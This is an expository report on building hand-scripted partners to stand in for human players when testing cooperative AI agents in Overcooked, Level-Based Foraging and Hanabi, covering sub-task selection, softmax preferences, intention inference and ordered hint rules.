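# Scripted Partners as Stand-ins for People in Tests of Cooperative AI

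## Why cooperative AI is tested with scripted partners

Cooperative AI is research on agents that share a goal with a partner and must fit their actions to the partner's to reach it. Much of this research uses games in which all players share one score. In this report, the "ego agent" is the AI agent being tested, and its "partner" is the program or person playing with it. A scripted partner is a program that follows handwritten rules, such as "fetch an onion, carry it to the nearest pot, start again". Researchers use scripted partners as stand-ins for people, who are costly to recruit and don't play the same way every time.

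Cooperative AI needs test partners because of a weakness in how game-playing agents learn. Most learn by self-play, playing many games with copies of themselves. Self-play produced agents that beat human experts at Go and other competitive games without ever training with a human. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) use two small examples to explain why this success should not carry over to cooperation. In the competitive example, the agent plans for the worst case, which would give it 3 points, and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative example, the agent assumes the human will choose well and aims for an outcome worth 8 points, but the human makes a mistake and both get 1.

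Two copies of one agent can also settle on an arbitrary convention, a shared way of acting or signalling that works only if both partners follow it. Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents that moved around a ring-shaped kitchen in only one direction. People didn't follow this convention, so the agents kept colliding with them until the people gave way. A high score in self-play is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will work with an unfamiliar partner, which for an assistant means a person.

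### The three games

Most of the evidence on scripted partners comes from three games. One is Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues simplified from a commercial video game. Two cooks share a small grid kitchen. At each timestep a cook moves up, down, left or right, stays put, or "interacts" with the tile in front, such as by picking up an onion. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps, tip the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving counter, which earns the team 20 points. Onions and dishes never run out. The five standard kitchens pose different problems. Cramped Room makes collisions likely, Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a shorter route to different jobs, and in Coordination Ring both cooks circle the same loop. In Forced Coordination neither cook can serve a soup alone, and in Counter Circuit passing onions across a counter is quicker than carrying them around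 it. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, added kitchens with tomatoes, where partners can disagree about what to cook.

Level-Based Foraging is simpler to look at. Agents and food items sit on a grid, each with a number called its level. An agent can stay still, move in four directions or try to load food next to it. As *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) sets out, loading succeeds if the levels of the agents loading together add up to at least the level of the food. Each of them then receives

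$$r^i = \frac{\text{food level} \times \text{level of agent } i}{\text{sum of all food levels} \times \text{sum of the loading agents' levels}}.$$

If a level-1 and a level-2 agent together collect a level-3 item on a board whose food levels total 6, they get rewards of 1/6 and 1/3. The rewards for clearing the board total 1. In the fully cooperative variant in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), every item's level equals the sum of all the agents' levels, so the agents can collect an item only if they all do it at the same time. They therefore have to coordinate on which item to walk to first.

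Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who see everyone's cards except their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, each with three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in another player's hand and uses up one of eight tokens. Discarding a card or completing a stack restores a token. If a player plays a card that does not fit, the team loses one of its three lives, and a team that loses all three scores zero. There are too few tokens to tell everybody everything, so good players infer more from the choice of hint, for example that a card someone points out is probably safe to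 play.

Hanabi also provides the clearest example of the evaluator's problem. Bard and colleagues took ten agents from separate training runs of one algorithm and the best agent from a second algorithm, and had them play two-player games in every combination. Pairing separately trained agents is called cross-play. The agents averaged 20 points or more with copies of themselves, but their scores fell sharply when they played with each other, and some got essentially nothing with any partner but themselves. Inspection showed that one agent used colour hints to mean "you can discard your fourth card", while another used them to indicate which card to play.

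### The quantity an evaluator wants

Yu and colleagues write down what a test of a cooperative agent is ultimately after. Call the ego agent's policy $\pi_A$; a policy is a rule that assigns actions, or probabilities of actions, to situations. Let $J(\pi_A, \pi_H)$ be the expected team score when the agent plays with a person whose policy is $\pi_H$, and let $P_H$ be the distribution of policies among the people the agent will meet. The target is

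$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_H \sim P_H}\left[J(\pi_A, \pi_H)\right].$$

Nobody knows $P_H$. An evaluator who uses stand-ins replaces it with a distribution $\hat{P}_H$ of their own choosing and computes the same average over that. In the common case of a fixed set of programs with equal weights, the result is just the mean score over the set. For policies that one can list, the error is

$$\sum_{\pi} \left(\hat{P}_H(\pi) - P_H(\pi)\right) J(\pi_A, \pi).$$

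Errors in the stand-ins' weights do a lot of harm when the agent's score varies widely with its partner's behaviour, but little when it scores about the same with everyone. A way of playing that no stand-in uses gets a weight of zero, however common it is among people.

In Distant Tomato, a kitchen from Yu and colleagues' experiments, the team can cook onion soup or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup is always the better choice. One agent had trained with a pool of self-play agents and their earlier versions, all of which had learned to cook onions. Another, trained by Yu and colleagues' own method, had also practised with partners that pursued odd preferences. With a script that only ever puts tomatoes in the pot, the first agent averaged 15.6 points and the second 277.9. With human players who went for onions, the averages were about 344 and 340. So if every partner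 goes for onions, the two agents do about equally well. If half behaved like the tomato script and the rest went for onions, the expected scores would be about 180 and 309, though this is a rough estimate because it combines games played with a script and games played with people. The size of the second agent's advantage depends on how many people insist on tomatoes, which can't be learned from games with the tomato script.

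Even a perfect sample of today's players could go out of date, because people change their behaviour in response to the agent once it is in use, as Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*.

### What can fill the partner's seat

Evaluators choose from six main kinds of partner:

- People, either volunteers or paid participants, who are the only direct source of evidence about $P_H$.
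- Scripted partners, which follow hand-written rules.
- Cloned partners, which learn to imitate recordings of human play.
- Preference-trained partners, which learn by trial and error from a reward that favours chosen events, such as picking up a dish.
- Self-play-trained partners, which learn with copies of themselves to maximise the game's own score.
- Random partners, which pick their actions by chance.

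Human participants pose practical problems besides cost. Bard and colleagues note that it is hard to recruit Hanabi players and to collect enough games before they tire. They add that online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which biases the data. Knott and colleagues tested robustness with people in Overcooked and found that differences between players obscured the results unless the sample was huge. Recent studies still use human participants. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) recruited 73 people to play with six agents, but they used people for two kitchens and programs for the rest of their tests.

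A script avoids these problems. It plays by the same rules every time, so two laboratories can run the same test, and anyone can read the rules to find out why a game went badly. It requires no recordings of human play. An evaluator can also write a script to show a particular behaviour. Yu and colleagues wrote theirs because cloned partners, in their experience, reproduced only a narrow part of what people do. One of their scripts keeps leaving dishes on the counters, and another divides its time between filling pots and delivering soup. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library with ready-made partners for all three games, includes the ideal teammate for some of its foraging scripts, which gives the highest possible score to measure an agent against. The main drawback of scripts is the labour they require. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rates rule-based partners as laborious to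 produce and hard to carry over to a new game.

### Origins in ad hoc teamwork

The idea of testing an agent with teammates it did not train with predates its use as a substitute for human trials. In 2010, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues challenged the field in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* to build an agent that could work with unfamiliar teammates without agreeing anything beforehand. Their example was a pick-up football game, in which a good player joins strangers, sees what the team lacks and fills the gap. Rescue robots sent to the same earthquake by different countries would have to do the same.

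They also proposed a way to compare two such agents. The evaluator draws a task and a competent team from a pool of teammates $A$, removes one member at random, and records the team's score with each agent in turn as the replacement. After many repetitions, the agent with the higher total is the better team player "over the set of possible teammates $A$", so the result doesn't cover teammates outside the pool. Each member of the pool must be competent, which means belonging to at least one team that reaches a minimum expected score on every task. This would exclude, for example, a cook who blocks the serving counter all game.

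Researchers used scripted partners from the start. In one of the paper's examples, a knowledgeable "ego agent" takes turns at a slot machine with a less capable teammate, whose one-line script is to always pull the arm with the best average so far. The ego agent must decide whether to pull the most profitable arm or one whose result will teach the teammate something. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015) instead put hand-written behaviours inside the ego agent in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, which introduced Level-Based Foraging. Their agent has a list of "types", each a program for how another player might act, and revises the probability of each type as it watches that player. They treated interaction with humans as a special case of the same problem, because people vary widely, expect a quick response and come with no description of how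 they will behave.

Stone and colleagues let the ego agent know the pool of possible partners, but not which of them it would face. Researchers now usually apply a stricter test and score agents on how they play with held-out partners, which were absent from training. Bard and colleagues recommended this for Hanabi, with a pool of either hand-coded or trained players. Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study coordination with new partners.

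### Three uses of the same script

Knott and colleagues wrote a set of short tests modelled on the unit tests of software engineering, in which a programmer writes down an awkward input and the correct output. In one test, the partner is a cook who stands still, as if the player had left the keyboard, and the ego agent passes if it takes over the partner's work within a time limit. A stress test like this needs a situation that could happen and a response that is clearly right, but the situation need not be common. The trained agents did badly, with none scoring above 65 per cent on the whole set. Failures of this kind count as evidence whatever people are like on average. Passes are weaker evidence, and Knott and colleagues say that a perfect score would not prove an agent robust.

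The same motionless cook could instead be part of a sample of human behaviour, in which case its frequency matters. If one player in two hundred goes idle, a set in which every third partner stands still is not representative. The equal weights in *JaxAHT* and most other benchmarks are a convenience and aren't based on how people behave. A script used as a sample needs behavioural fidelity, or close resemblance to recorded human play, and the set as a whole needs each behaviour in roughly the right proportion.

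An evaluator might also use a scripted cook as a predictor, on the theory that agents which cope with an idle partner will also score higher with people. Such a script could rank agents correctly without resembling a person, and even a lifelike script could fail to rank them if every agent did equally well with it. The only way to establish a script's predictive validity is to test the same agents with people. Carroll and colleagues did this with a partner cloned from human play. In simulation, agents trained with a model of human play clearly beat agents trained by self-play. With 60 human participants, the first group was still ahead in three of the five kitchens and roughly level in the other two, but its advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits and the clone could not.

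Success in one use does not carry over to another. When Knott and colleagues started training games from a wider range of situations, their agents did better on the stress tests but earned lower average rewards in validation games. Two evaluators who each saw only one of these results would have drawn opposite conclusions.

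## Writing a partner for a shared physical task: sub-tasks, intentions and preferences

In Overcooked and Level-Based Foraging, players walk to objects and act on them, and a script for either game usually has two layers. The upper layer picks a sub-task, such as fetching a dish, as the script's intention, and the lower layer turns it into single moves. *Towards Real-time Adaptation of Embodied Agent in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) divides Overcooked play the same way, with a player determining the current sub-task and then carrying it out with the game's six actions.

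### What the script may observe

The easiest choice is to let the script read the game's internal state, as Yu and colleagues did. *DuoCook* (2026), a cooking benchmark that tests visual planning, goes further by giving its script the positions of all stations and the currently possible operations, so the script never has to aim.

Full access to the game state keeps the rules short and makes failures easier to trace, since a bad move can't result from wrong information about the kitchen. It is also partly realistic, because human Overcooked players see the whole kitchen on the screen, though they don't attend to all of it at once. A script with full access can turn to get a dish on the same timestep that a pot behind it finishes, every time. An author who wants a less attentive partner can give the script a state that is a few timesteps old, or let it check a pot only from nearby.

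The *DuoCook* script has perfect information, but it completed 20.2 per cent of its orders on average over 20 maps and made no correct deliveries on six of them. The paper treats the script as a reference for what is feasible, not as an upper bound.

*DuoCook*'s two scripted cooks skip any station that the other has claimed, which is easy to arrange when both run the same program. An unfamiliar ego agent doesn't post claims, and neither does a person. A script meant to stand in for a person should therefore infer the ego agent's intention from what a person could see, namely where the agent is, what it is carrying and how it has been moving.

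### Sub-tasks and their conditions

Most Overcooked sub-tasks consist of going to a location and interacting with what is there. Each needs a condition that makes it available and another that ends it. A minimal list for a kitchen that serves only onion soup might look like this:

| Sub-task | Available when | Finished when |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch an onion | Hands are empty and a pot has room | Holding an onion |
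| Fill a pot | Holding an onion and a pot has room | The onion is in the pot |
| Fetch a dish | Hands are empty and a soup needs a dish | Holding a dish |
| Collect a soup | Holding a dish and a soup is ready | Holding a soup |
| Deliver | Holding a soup | The soup is on the serving counter |
| Put down | Holding something useless and a counter is free | Hands are empty |

The condition "a soup needs a dish" has to be defined more exactly in code. Yu and colleagues give a usable definition in a list of game events they drew up for training agents. Picking up a dish counts as useful if no dish is lying on a counter and the players hold fewer dishes than there are soups, finished or unfinished. Without a test like this, both cooks may fetch a dish for the same soup.

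The effect of leaving a sub-task off the list can be just as visible. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) includes rule code for an Overcooked cook, with separate branches for holding an onion, holding a plate and having empty hands. If the cook has an onion and all the pots are in use, it stands still, because the code has no rule for putting things down. It should drop the onion, take a plate and serve the soup that is ready.

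Including or omitting one sub-task in a partner's script can greatly change the scores of the agents tested with it. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested five trained agents with two hand-written cooks, one that only loads the pot and one that also starts it. All five agents scored far higher with the cook that starts the pot. The best agent's average reward rose from 36 to 341, and the weakest agent's from 11 to 81. An evaluator who forgot the "start" sub-task would have recorded the low scores and might have blamed the agents.

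In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) reduced all sub-tasks to a single form, Merge(X, Y), which means bringing X and Y to the same place. Chopping a tomato merges an unchopped tomato with a knife, and serving merges a full plate with the delivery square. The recipe fixes only part of the order. Once the tomato and lettuce for a salad are chopped, the cooks can combine them and then plate them, or plate either one first and add the other. Two cooks with the same list of sub-tasks can therefore get in each other's way by following different valid orders.

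### Choosing a sub-task

The simplest selection rule is a fixed order of priority. When the scripted partner in *DuoCook* is holding something, its priorities are, in order, to deliver, wash, plate, fill a bowl or pot, and place the item on a chopping board. When its hands are empty, it follows a similar list that starts with finished dishes, and ties go to the oldest order.

The public Overcooked-AI code contains a comparable script, the "greedy human model". With empty hands, it goes for a dish if a soup is cooking or ready and the other player isn't holding a dish. Otherwise it goes for an onion. It takes onions to a pot, dishes to a soup and soups to the serving counter, always choosing the location that is quickest to reach. Users can switch on random variation in its choice of destination and in its individual moves. Despite the script's name, its programmers chose its priorities by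 intuition rather than from recordings of people. According to a comment in the code, it may not work in kitchens such as Forced Coordination, where one cook can't make a soup alone.

Priority lists are easy to read and to repeat. Their weakness is that they describe a sensible worker with no tastes, while the tomato example from Distant Tomato depends entirely on a partner's taste. Yu and colleagues went to the other extreme and gave each script one or two favourite events:

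- *Onion Placement* and *Tomato Placement* always try to put that ingredient into a pot.
- *Delivery* takes a ready soup to the serving area whenever it can.
- *Onion*, *Tomato* and *Dish Everywhere* keep putting the named object on the counters.
- *Onion* and *Tomato Placement and Delivery* spend half their time filling pots and the other half trying to deliver soup.
- *Onion to Middle Counter*, written only for Counter Circuit, keeps putting onions at random places on the central counter.

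The three Overcooked scripts in *JaxAHT* differ in which sub-tasks they perform. "Onion" collects onions and puts them in pots. "Plate" fetches plates, plates the finished soup and delivers it. "Independent" does the whole job, from collecting onions to delivering soup. Each has an adjustable probability of leaving its onions or plates on a counter, which may help a partner who picks them up but clutter the kitchen if nobody does.

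Teiletche and colleagues wrote four partners for each of four games. In their Predator-Prey game, two hunters can catch rabbits alone for a small reward or stags together for a larger one. In Rendezvous, two players score only if they meet at one of four landmarks.

| Game | Hand-written partners |
|---|---|
| Overcooked | Only loads the pot; fetches a dish and serves; loads and starts the pot; waits at the pot and then serves |
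| Level-Based Foraging | Goes to the nearest food; to food near the middle of the team; to the food cheapest for the ego agent to reach; waits at its food until the ego agent is adjacent |
| Predator-Prey | Chases the nearest prey; the prey the ego agent is also pressing; only rabbits; only stags |
| Rendezvous | Goes to the nearest landmark; to the farthest; to the one closest to the ego agent; approaches the ego agent and then leaves for a far landmark |

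A single formula can express most of these rules. Let $p_k$ be the script's preference for sub-task $k$, from 0 for indifference to 1 for a favourite, with negative values for dislikes. Let $u_k$ be the urgency of the sub-task in the current state and $d_k$ the number of steps it would take. The script gives each available sub-task a value and turns the values into probabilities with a softmax, a function that favours high values without ruling out low ones:

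$$U_k = w_p\,p_k + w_u\,u_k - w_d\,d_k, \qquad P(k) = \frac{e^{U_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{U_j/\tau}}.$$

The weights $w_p$, $w_u$ and $w_d$ set how much each consideration counts. The temperature $\tau$ controls how random the choice is. The script nearly always takes the best option when $\tau$ is close to zero, and chooses almost evenly among the options when $\tau$ is high.

This example of one decision uses invented numbers. A scripted cook has empty hands. Pot A holds a finished soup, pot B holds one onion, and a plated soup sits on a distant counter. The weights are $w_u = 3$ and $w_d = 1/4$, the temperature is 1, and the cook's favourite sub-task is fetching onions ($p_k = 1$). The last three columns give the chance of each choice as the preference weight rises.

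| Sub-task | Urgency | Steps | Value without preference | $w_p = 0$ | $w_p = 1$ | $w_p = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch an onion for pot B | 1/3 | 4 | 0 | 21% | 42% | 67% |
| Fetch a dish for pot A | 1 | 8 | 1 | 58% | 42% | 24% |
| Deliver the stray soup | 1 | 12 | 0 | 21% | 16% | 9% |

With no preference, the cook most often fetches a dish, because the finished soup is urgent and fairly close. At a preference weight of 1, the cook is equally likely to fetch an onion or a dish. At 2, the cook leaves the finished soup waiting and goes for an onion two times in three. This preference matters for testing because it is a lasting tendency that lowers the team's score, and the ego agent has to notice it and work around it.

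The result depends only on the weights divided by the temperature, so doubling all three weights has the same effect as halving the temperature. Raising the temperature also weakens a preference. In the last column, a temperature of 4 would cut the onion's share from 67 to 42 per cent, and a partner designed to stubbornly prefer onions would start to look careless.

With a softmax, the way the sub-tasks are listed also affects how often the partner chooses each kind. Suppose the kitchen has two onion crates, equally far away, and the author lists each as a separate sub-task. Even if the partner has no preferences, its total chance of going for an onion rises from 21 to 35 per cent because onions now appear twice. The script can avoid this by choosing the kind of sub-task first and then the nearest location.

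The published scripts correspond to particular settings of the formula. A very large preference weight gives Yu and colleagues' *Placement* scripts. Widely spaced urgencies and a temperature near zero give a priority list. Three of the "greedy" foraging scripts in *JaxAHT* use little besides the distance term, and go for the food closest to themselves, to their teammate or to the two on average. Two others ignore distance and go for the food with the lowest or highest level. A partner that goes for the food closest to itself leaves the ego agent to follow, whereas one that goes for the food closest to the ego agent follows the ego agent. An agent that has only learned to lead could do well with the second partner and badly with the first, so a set with only one of them would not test whether the agent can both lead and follow.

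The formula shows the author's assumptions but does not justify them. The weights are guesses until somebody compares the script with recorded human play.

### Keeping to a choice

If a script applied the selection rule afresh on every timestep, the cook would keep turning back between the onions and the dishes. With the probabilities in the middle column of the table above, two successive draws would differ about 62 per cent of the time. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* describes an agent that similarly alternated between incompatible actions because its objectives conflicted. An ego agent could infer almost nothing about such a partner's intention from its movements.

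Designers usually make a scripted partner commit to a sub-task. *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (2024) uses Overcooked partners that prefer certain ingredients and recipes. Each finishes its sub-task before drawing another at random from those it prefers. The paper argues that partners built on preferences behave more like people than partners trained by reinforcement learning with a bonus for diversity, but its experiments involved no people and so did not test this claim.

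A cook that fully commits to each sub-task fails just as visibly. It carries its onion all the way to a pot that the ego agent filled several steps earlier, or goes on stacking dishes while a finished soup waits. The online game Veloren uses a compromise. According to the documentation of *Function choose*, part of the code that controls the game's characters, a character carries an action through unless a more urgent one comes up. The program checks on every tick, but doesn't interrupt an action for an equally good alternative. A scripted cook following this rule would draw a new sub-task when the current one finishes, when it becomes impossible, or when a task in a higher urgency class comes up.

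The foraging scripts in *JaxAHT* differ in how far ahead they plan. The "sequential" partners decide the order in which to collect all the food before the game starts. They go by rows or columns, forwards or backwards, or by distance from the agent, nearest or farthest first. The greedy partners choose their next item during play. A sequential partner is a demanding test for the ego agent, which has to work out the order without being able to infer it from the board, but the partner is also predictable because it keeps the same order for the whole game.

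### Moving, waiting and getting stuck

Once the script has an intention, a search algorithm can find the shortest path across the free floor squares, but the ego agent may be in the way. If the path-finder ignores the ego agent, the script will push against it until it moves. If the path-finder treats the ego agent as a wall, the script will make needless detours around it when it is about to move, and will find no path at all when it blocks a corridor one square wide.

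Path-finding that steers around the other player can still fail when both players use it. Wang and colleagues counted "shuffles", actions that undo the previous one, such as stepping left and then right. In one of their examples, two cooks trying to pass each other both step left, then both step right, over and over, without colliding or getting past. Pairs of agents that each took the quickest sub-task, regardless of what the other was doing, averaged about 17 shuffles in games of at most 100 timesteps.

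Random actions can break this kind of symmetry. If neither player has moved or turned since the last timestep, the greedy human model picks at random from the actions that would change the players' positions. This works for a standstill, but not for the shuffling cooks, who move on every timestep. To catch those, a script has to track more than the last timestep, for instance by checking whether a player has returned to the same square several times without finishing anything.

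The two players can also block each other through what they hold. In Wang and colleagues' kitchens, some pairs got stuck with one cook holding a plate and the other holding the lettuce that belonged on it, because neither put their item down for the other to pick up. The table of sub-tasks makes "put down" available only when the object has no use, but a player also needs to be able to put down a useful object when both players have their hands full.

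Yu and colleagues' scripts walk to a random empty cell when they have no sub-task to do, as happens to *Onion Placement* when all the pots are full. This moves them out of doorways, but an ego agent may infer an intention from the random movement. For example, it may expect a cook walking towards the dish rack to fetch a dish.

An ego agent learns little from a partner that stands still. In *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration*, the ego agent prepares dishes in one room and passes them to a scripted partner in another. The kitchen has six ingredients and nine recipes, and the partner touches only what it prefers. One tested agent had a cautious fallback policy that rarely made the preferred dish, so the partner stood still most of the time. The paper's own agent, which had learned to explore, succeeded in about 55 per cent of episodes, and the rival methods in about 10 per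 cent. Those scores partly measure how well an agent deals with an unresponsive partner, and a more expressive script would have made the same preferences easier to discover.

A script can also be designed specifically to wait. The "entitled" forager in *JaxAHT* picks a pair of adjacent squares for each food item and doesn't approach until its teammate is standing on one of them. It then takes the other square and loads. Two copies would normally wait for each other for the rest of the game, but the script does well with a partner that goes first. Teiletche and colleagues' waiting forager is less demanding because it walks to its food before waiting, so the ego agent can at least see which item it has chosen.

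### Random error and speed

The softmax already produces errors of choice. A script can also make errors of execution, where its intention is sensible but it takes the wrong action. The usual way to produce these is to have the script take a random action with a small fixed probability, and the partners in *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* have a setting for this. Even a small probability can make errors likely over a whole errand. If a script picks one of Overcooked's six actions at random on a tenth of its timesteps, and only one action is right each time, it will complete a 12-step errand without an error about 35 per cent of the time.

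Some slips also do more harm than others. A wrong step usually wastes two timesteps, one to make it and one to undo it. A wrong "interact" can put an onion into a pot of tomatoes, and in Distant Tomato a mixed soup earns nothing. An author who only wants the partner to move a little clumsily can confine the random actions to movement. Independent slips are a crude model of human error, since a person who misunderstands the recipe will make the same mistake every time.

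Speed is easy to overlook because most scripts act on every timestep. People playing in real time do not, so some studies slow the AI agent down when it plays with them. A script that is too fast may do most of the cooking itself and make a weak ego agent look better than it is. An author can make the script act on only some timesteps or pause each time it finishes a sub-task. Skipping timesteps makes the scripted cook occupy corridors for longer, whereas a cook that pauses between sub-tasks gets in the way only where it stops.

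Recordings of human play don't always help in choosing a partner's speed. In the foraging games that *JaxAHT* collected from people, the game advanced one step each time the player pressed a key, up to a limit of 50 steps. A player could think for a minute between moves without using up any steps, so the step counts don't measure how fast people act.

### Inferring what the ego agent is doing

All the scripts so far respond to the state of the kitchen and, at most, to the ego agent's position or what it is carrying. A more capable partner would notice that the ego agent is heading for the dish rack, and would fetch an onion instead of a dish. Wang and colleagues' method for this, Bayesian Delegation, infers which sub-task would best explain the other player's recent moves.

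The method starts by listing every way of assigning the players to the sub-tasks. With two players and two sub-tasks there are four such allocations, including two in which both players work on the same thing. Any allocation containing a sub-task whose conditions are not met gets a probability of zero. Of the rest, those that would take less time start with more weight. The agent then updates the weights after each timestep with Bayes' rule. For an allocation $m$, which gives player $i$ the sub-task $m(i)$, and a history $H$ of states $s_t$ and actions $a_{i,t}$,

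$$P(m \mid H) \propto P(m)\prod_t \prod_i e^{\beta\, Q_{m(i)}(s_t,\, a_{i,t})}.$$

$Q$, which a planning algorithm computes, measures how much an action helps to complete a sub-task. The number $\beta$ is how efficient the agent assumes the players are. The agent treats their moves as random and learns nothing from them when $\beta$ is zero, and treats every step as deliberate when $\beta$ is very high. It resets the initial weights whenever a sub-task is completed or becomes available.

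An invented example shows the effect of $\beta$. The ego agent stands between the dishes on its left and the onions on its right, and the script initially gives each destination a probability of 50 per cent. Each step takes the ego agent one square closer to one destination and one square further from the other, and the script scores a move by the distance that remains. With $\beta = 1$, one step to the left raises the probability of "dish" to 88 per cent, and a second raises it to 98. With $\beta = 0.25$, two steps raise it only to 73 per cent. If $\beta$ is too high, the script will infer a destination too confidently whenever the ego agent steps aside to let the scripted partner pass.

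After the update, the agent picks the most probable allocation and does its own part. If the players have different sub-tasks, it predicts the other player's route, assuming everyone else stands still, and plans its own route around that prediction. If they share a sub-task, it plans as though it controlled both players, then carries out its own half of the plan. This lets a pair pass objects across a counter without having agreed to do so.

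The script can also use the inference in the selection formula, which takes less computation because it leaves out the joint planning. The script subtracts from each sub-task's value a penalty proportional to the probability that the ego agent is already doing it. In the kitchen example with no preference, if the penalty weight is 3 and the ego agent is 98 per cent likely to be fetching the dish, the script's own chance of going for a dish falls from 58 to 7 per cent. The other two sub-tasks share the rest almost equally.

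Wang and colleagues tested the full method in three kitchens with three recipes each. Pairs that used it finished in 35 timesteps on average and completed 98 per cent of the sub-tasks, with about one shuffle per game. Pairs of greedy agents took 71 timesteps and completed 57 per cent.

In one intermediate version of the method, agents kept the sensible starting weights but never updated them. They took 38 timesteps, only slightly more than with the full method. In the other, agents updated their beliefs but started from equal weights, and they took 50. On average, a good first guess about who should do what helped more than watching the other player. Watching mattered most in harder cases, such as making a salad in a divided kitchen, where neither cook could do everything and both had to settle on the same order of assembly. This suggests that someone writing a script should get the conditions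 and distances right before adding any inference.

Some evidence also suggests that Bayesian Delegation's inferences resemble people's. Wang and colleagues showed 45 participants six scenes of two cooks and asked them, as each scene unfolded, how likely the cooks were to be doing particular sub-tasks. Bayesian Delegation matched the participants' average judgements better than any of four simpler methods, without having been fitted to human data. However, the participants were only watching, and people who infer intentions well as observers may not act on them while they are cooking.

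A partner this accommodating makes up for some of the ego agent's faults. The greedy agent needed 71 timesteps with a copy of itself and 59 with a Bayesian partner. But the Bayesian partner also made the differences between agents clearer. The five kinds of agent took between 35 and 59 timesteps with it, and between 59 and 71 with a greedy partner. Their ranking was almost the same with either partner. A poor partner can slow every team so much that the agents' results differ little.

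The main gap in Bayesian Delegation is that an agent can't tell when its own share of a joint sub-task is over. If one cook has to pass a lettuce across a divider for the other to chop, the first cook should be free to move on once the lettuce is on the counter. But the method treats the sub-task as unfinished until the lettuce is chopped, so the first cook can't start the next job until then.

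## Writing a partner for a game of hints: ordered rules and conventions

A script for Overcooked can choose a sensible sub-task from the state of the kitchen. In Hanabi, players can't see their own cards, so a script depends on its partner's hints and must give useful hints in return. Whoever writes the script must decide how it gives and interprets hints, and both must fit the partner's habits to work.

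*Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (Canaan, Gao and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two layers of meaning in a hint. The literal layer is the stated fact, such as "your leftmost card is a 2". The implied layer is what the listener infers from the speaker's choice of hint. If some of the 1s are on the table, most players who hear this hint will assume the 2 is playable, even though they haven't been told its colour. Over time, groups also develop conventions, such as discarding unidentified cards from oldest to newest.

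*Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents* (Walton-Rivers, Williams and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of how much a hint's effect depends on the listener. A red 1 is on the table and the other four stacks are empty. The partner holds another red 1, which is now useless, and a blue 1, which is playable. The hint "1" would point out both cards, but "blue" points out only the playable one, and a listener who expects hints to be about playable cards will play it.

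A listener who reads hints literally will do the opposite. This calculation assumes that the partner's other three cards are neither blue nor 1s, and ignores the cards it can see in the speaker's hand. After "blue", three of the ten possible blue cards are playable, a chance of only 30 per cent. After "1", each of the two cards has a 12 in 14 chance of being playable, or 86 per cent, although one is useless. A literal player that accepts this risk will play one of them, with an even chance of losing a life.

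### An ordered list of rules

Most Hanabi scripts are ordered lists of rules. In *Evolving Agents for the Hanabi 2018 CIG Competition*, Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2018) define a rule as a function that takes the state of the game and returns either a legal move or nothing. The script goes down its list and makes the first move that a rule returns. Each rule may use only information available to the player whose turn it is.

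IGGI, one of Walton-Rivers and colleagues' scripts, has five rules. For example, suppose all five stacks have reached 1, so every 2 is playable, and the team has three hint tokens. IGGI knows that its newest card is a 2, but not which colour, and knows nothing about its other cards. Its partner has received no hints. The partner's oldest card is the last green 2 in the game, and none of the partner's other cards is playable.

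| IGGI's rules, in order | What the rule does | This turn |
|---|---|---|
| PlayIfCertain | Plays a playable card if IGGI knows its colour and rank | Does not apply, as IGGI doesn't know the colour |
| PlaySafeCard | Plays a card that must be playable, whatever it is | Applies, so IGGI plays its 2 |
| TellAnyoneAboutUsefulCard | Tells the next player with a useful card its colour or rank | Not reached |
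| OsawaDiscard | Discards a card that can't be played | Not reached |
| DiscardOldestFirst | Discards the card held longest | Not reached |

The team gains a point. Now suppose the partner is also an IGGI. It has nothing to play, sees nothing playable in the first player's hand to hint about, and knows of no useless card, so it discards its oldest card, the green 2. The green stack can now never grow past 1, so the highest possible score drops from 25 to 21.

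If the first player's second and third rules change places, it gives a hint before playing its 2. If it hints "2", the partner will know that the card is safe and play it, and the first player can still play its own 2 on the next turn. The hint "green" would be much less useful, because a green card could be anything from a 2 to a 5 and might not be playable yet. It also wouldn't protect the card from being discarded, since DiscardOldestFirst ignores hints. Walton-Rivers and colleagues' description of the hint rule allows either hint, so an author who copies the rule has to decide which one it gives first.

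Neither order is always right. Canaan and colleagues used an automated search to find good lists, then checked whether playing or hinting came first in the best ones. Playing came first in 12 of 20 lists for two-player games and in 19 of 20 for larger games. The researchers suspect that with two players it is often worth delaying a play to give a hint that stops the partner from discarding something important, whereas in a larger group somebody else can give the hint.

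An ordered list of rules can also fail to produce a move. Hanabi doesn't allow a discard while the team has all eight tokens, and in a two-player game the partner's opening hand contains no 1s about 15 per cent of the time. If "useful" means playable now, IGGI then has nothing to play, nothing to hint about and no legal discard, so none of its rules applies. A related script, Piers, avoids this by including a random hint near the end of its list.

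### How the published scripts differ

*JaxAHT* uses eight scripts in its Hanabi test set, seven from Walton-Rivers and colleagues and one, SmartBot, by Arthur O'Dwyer.

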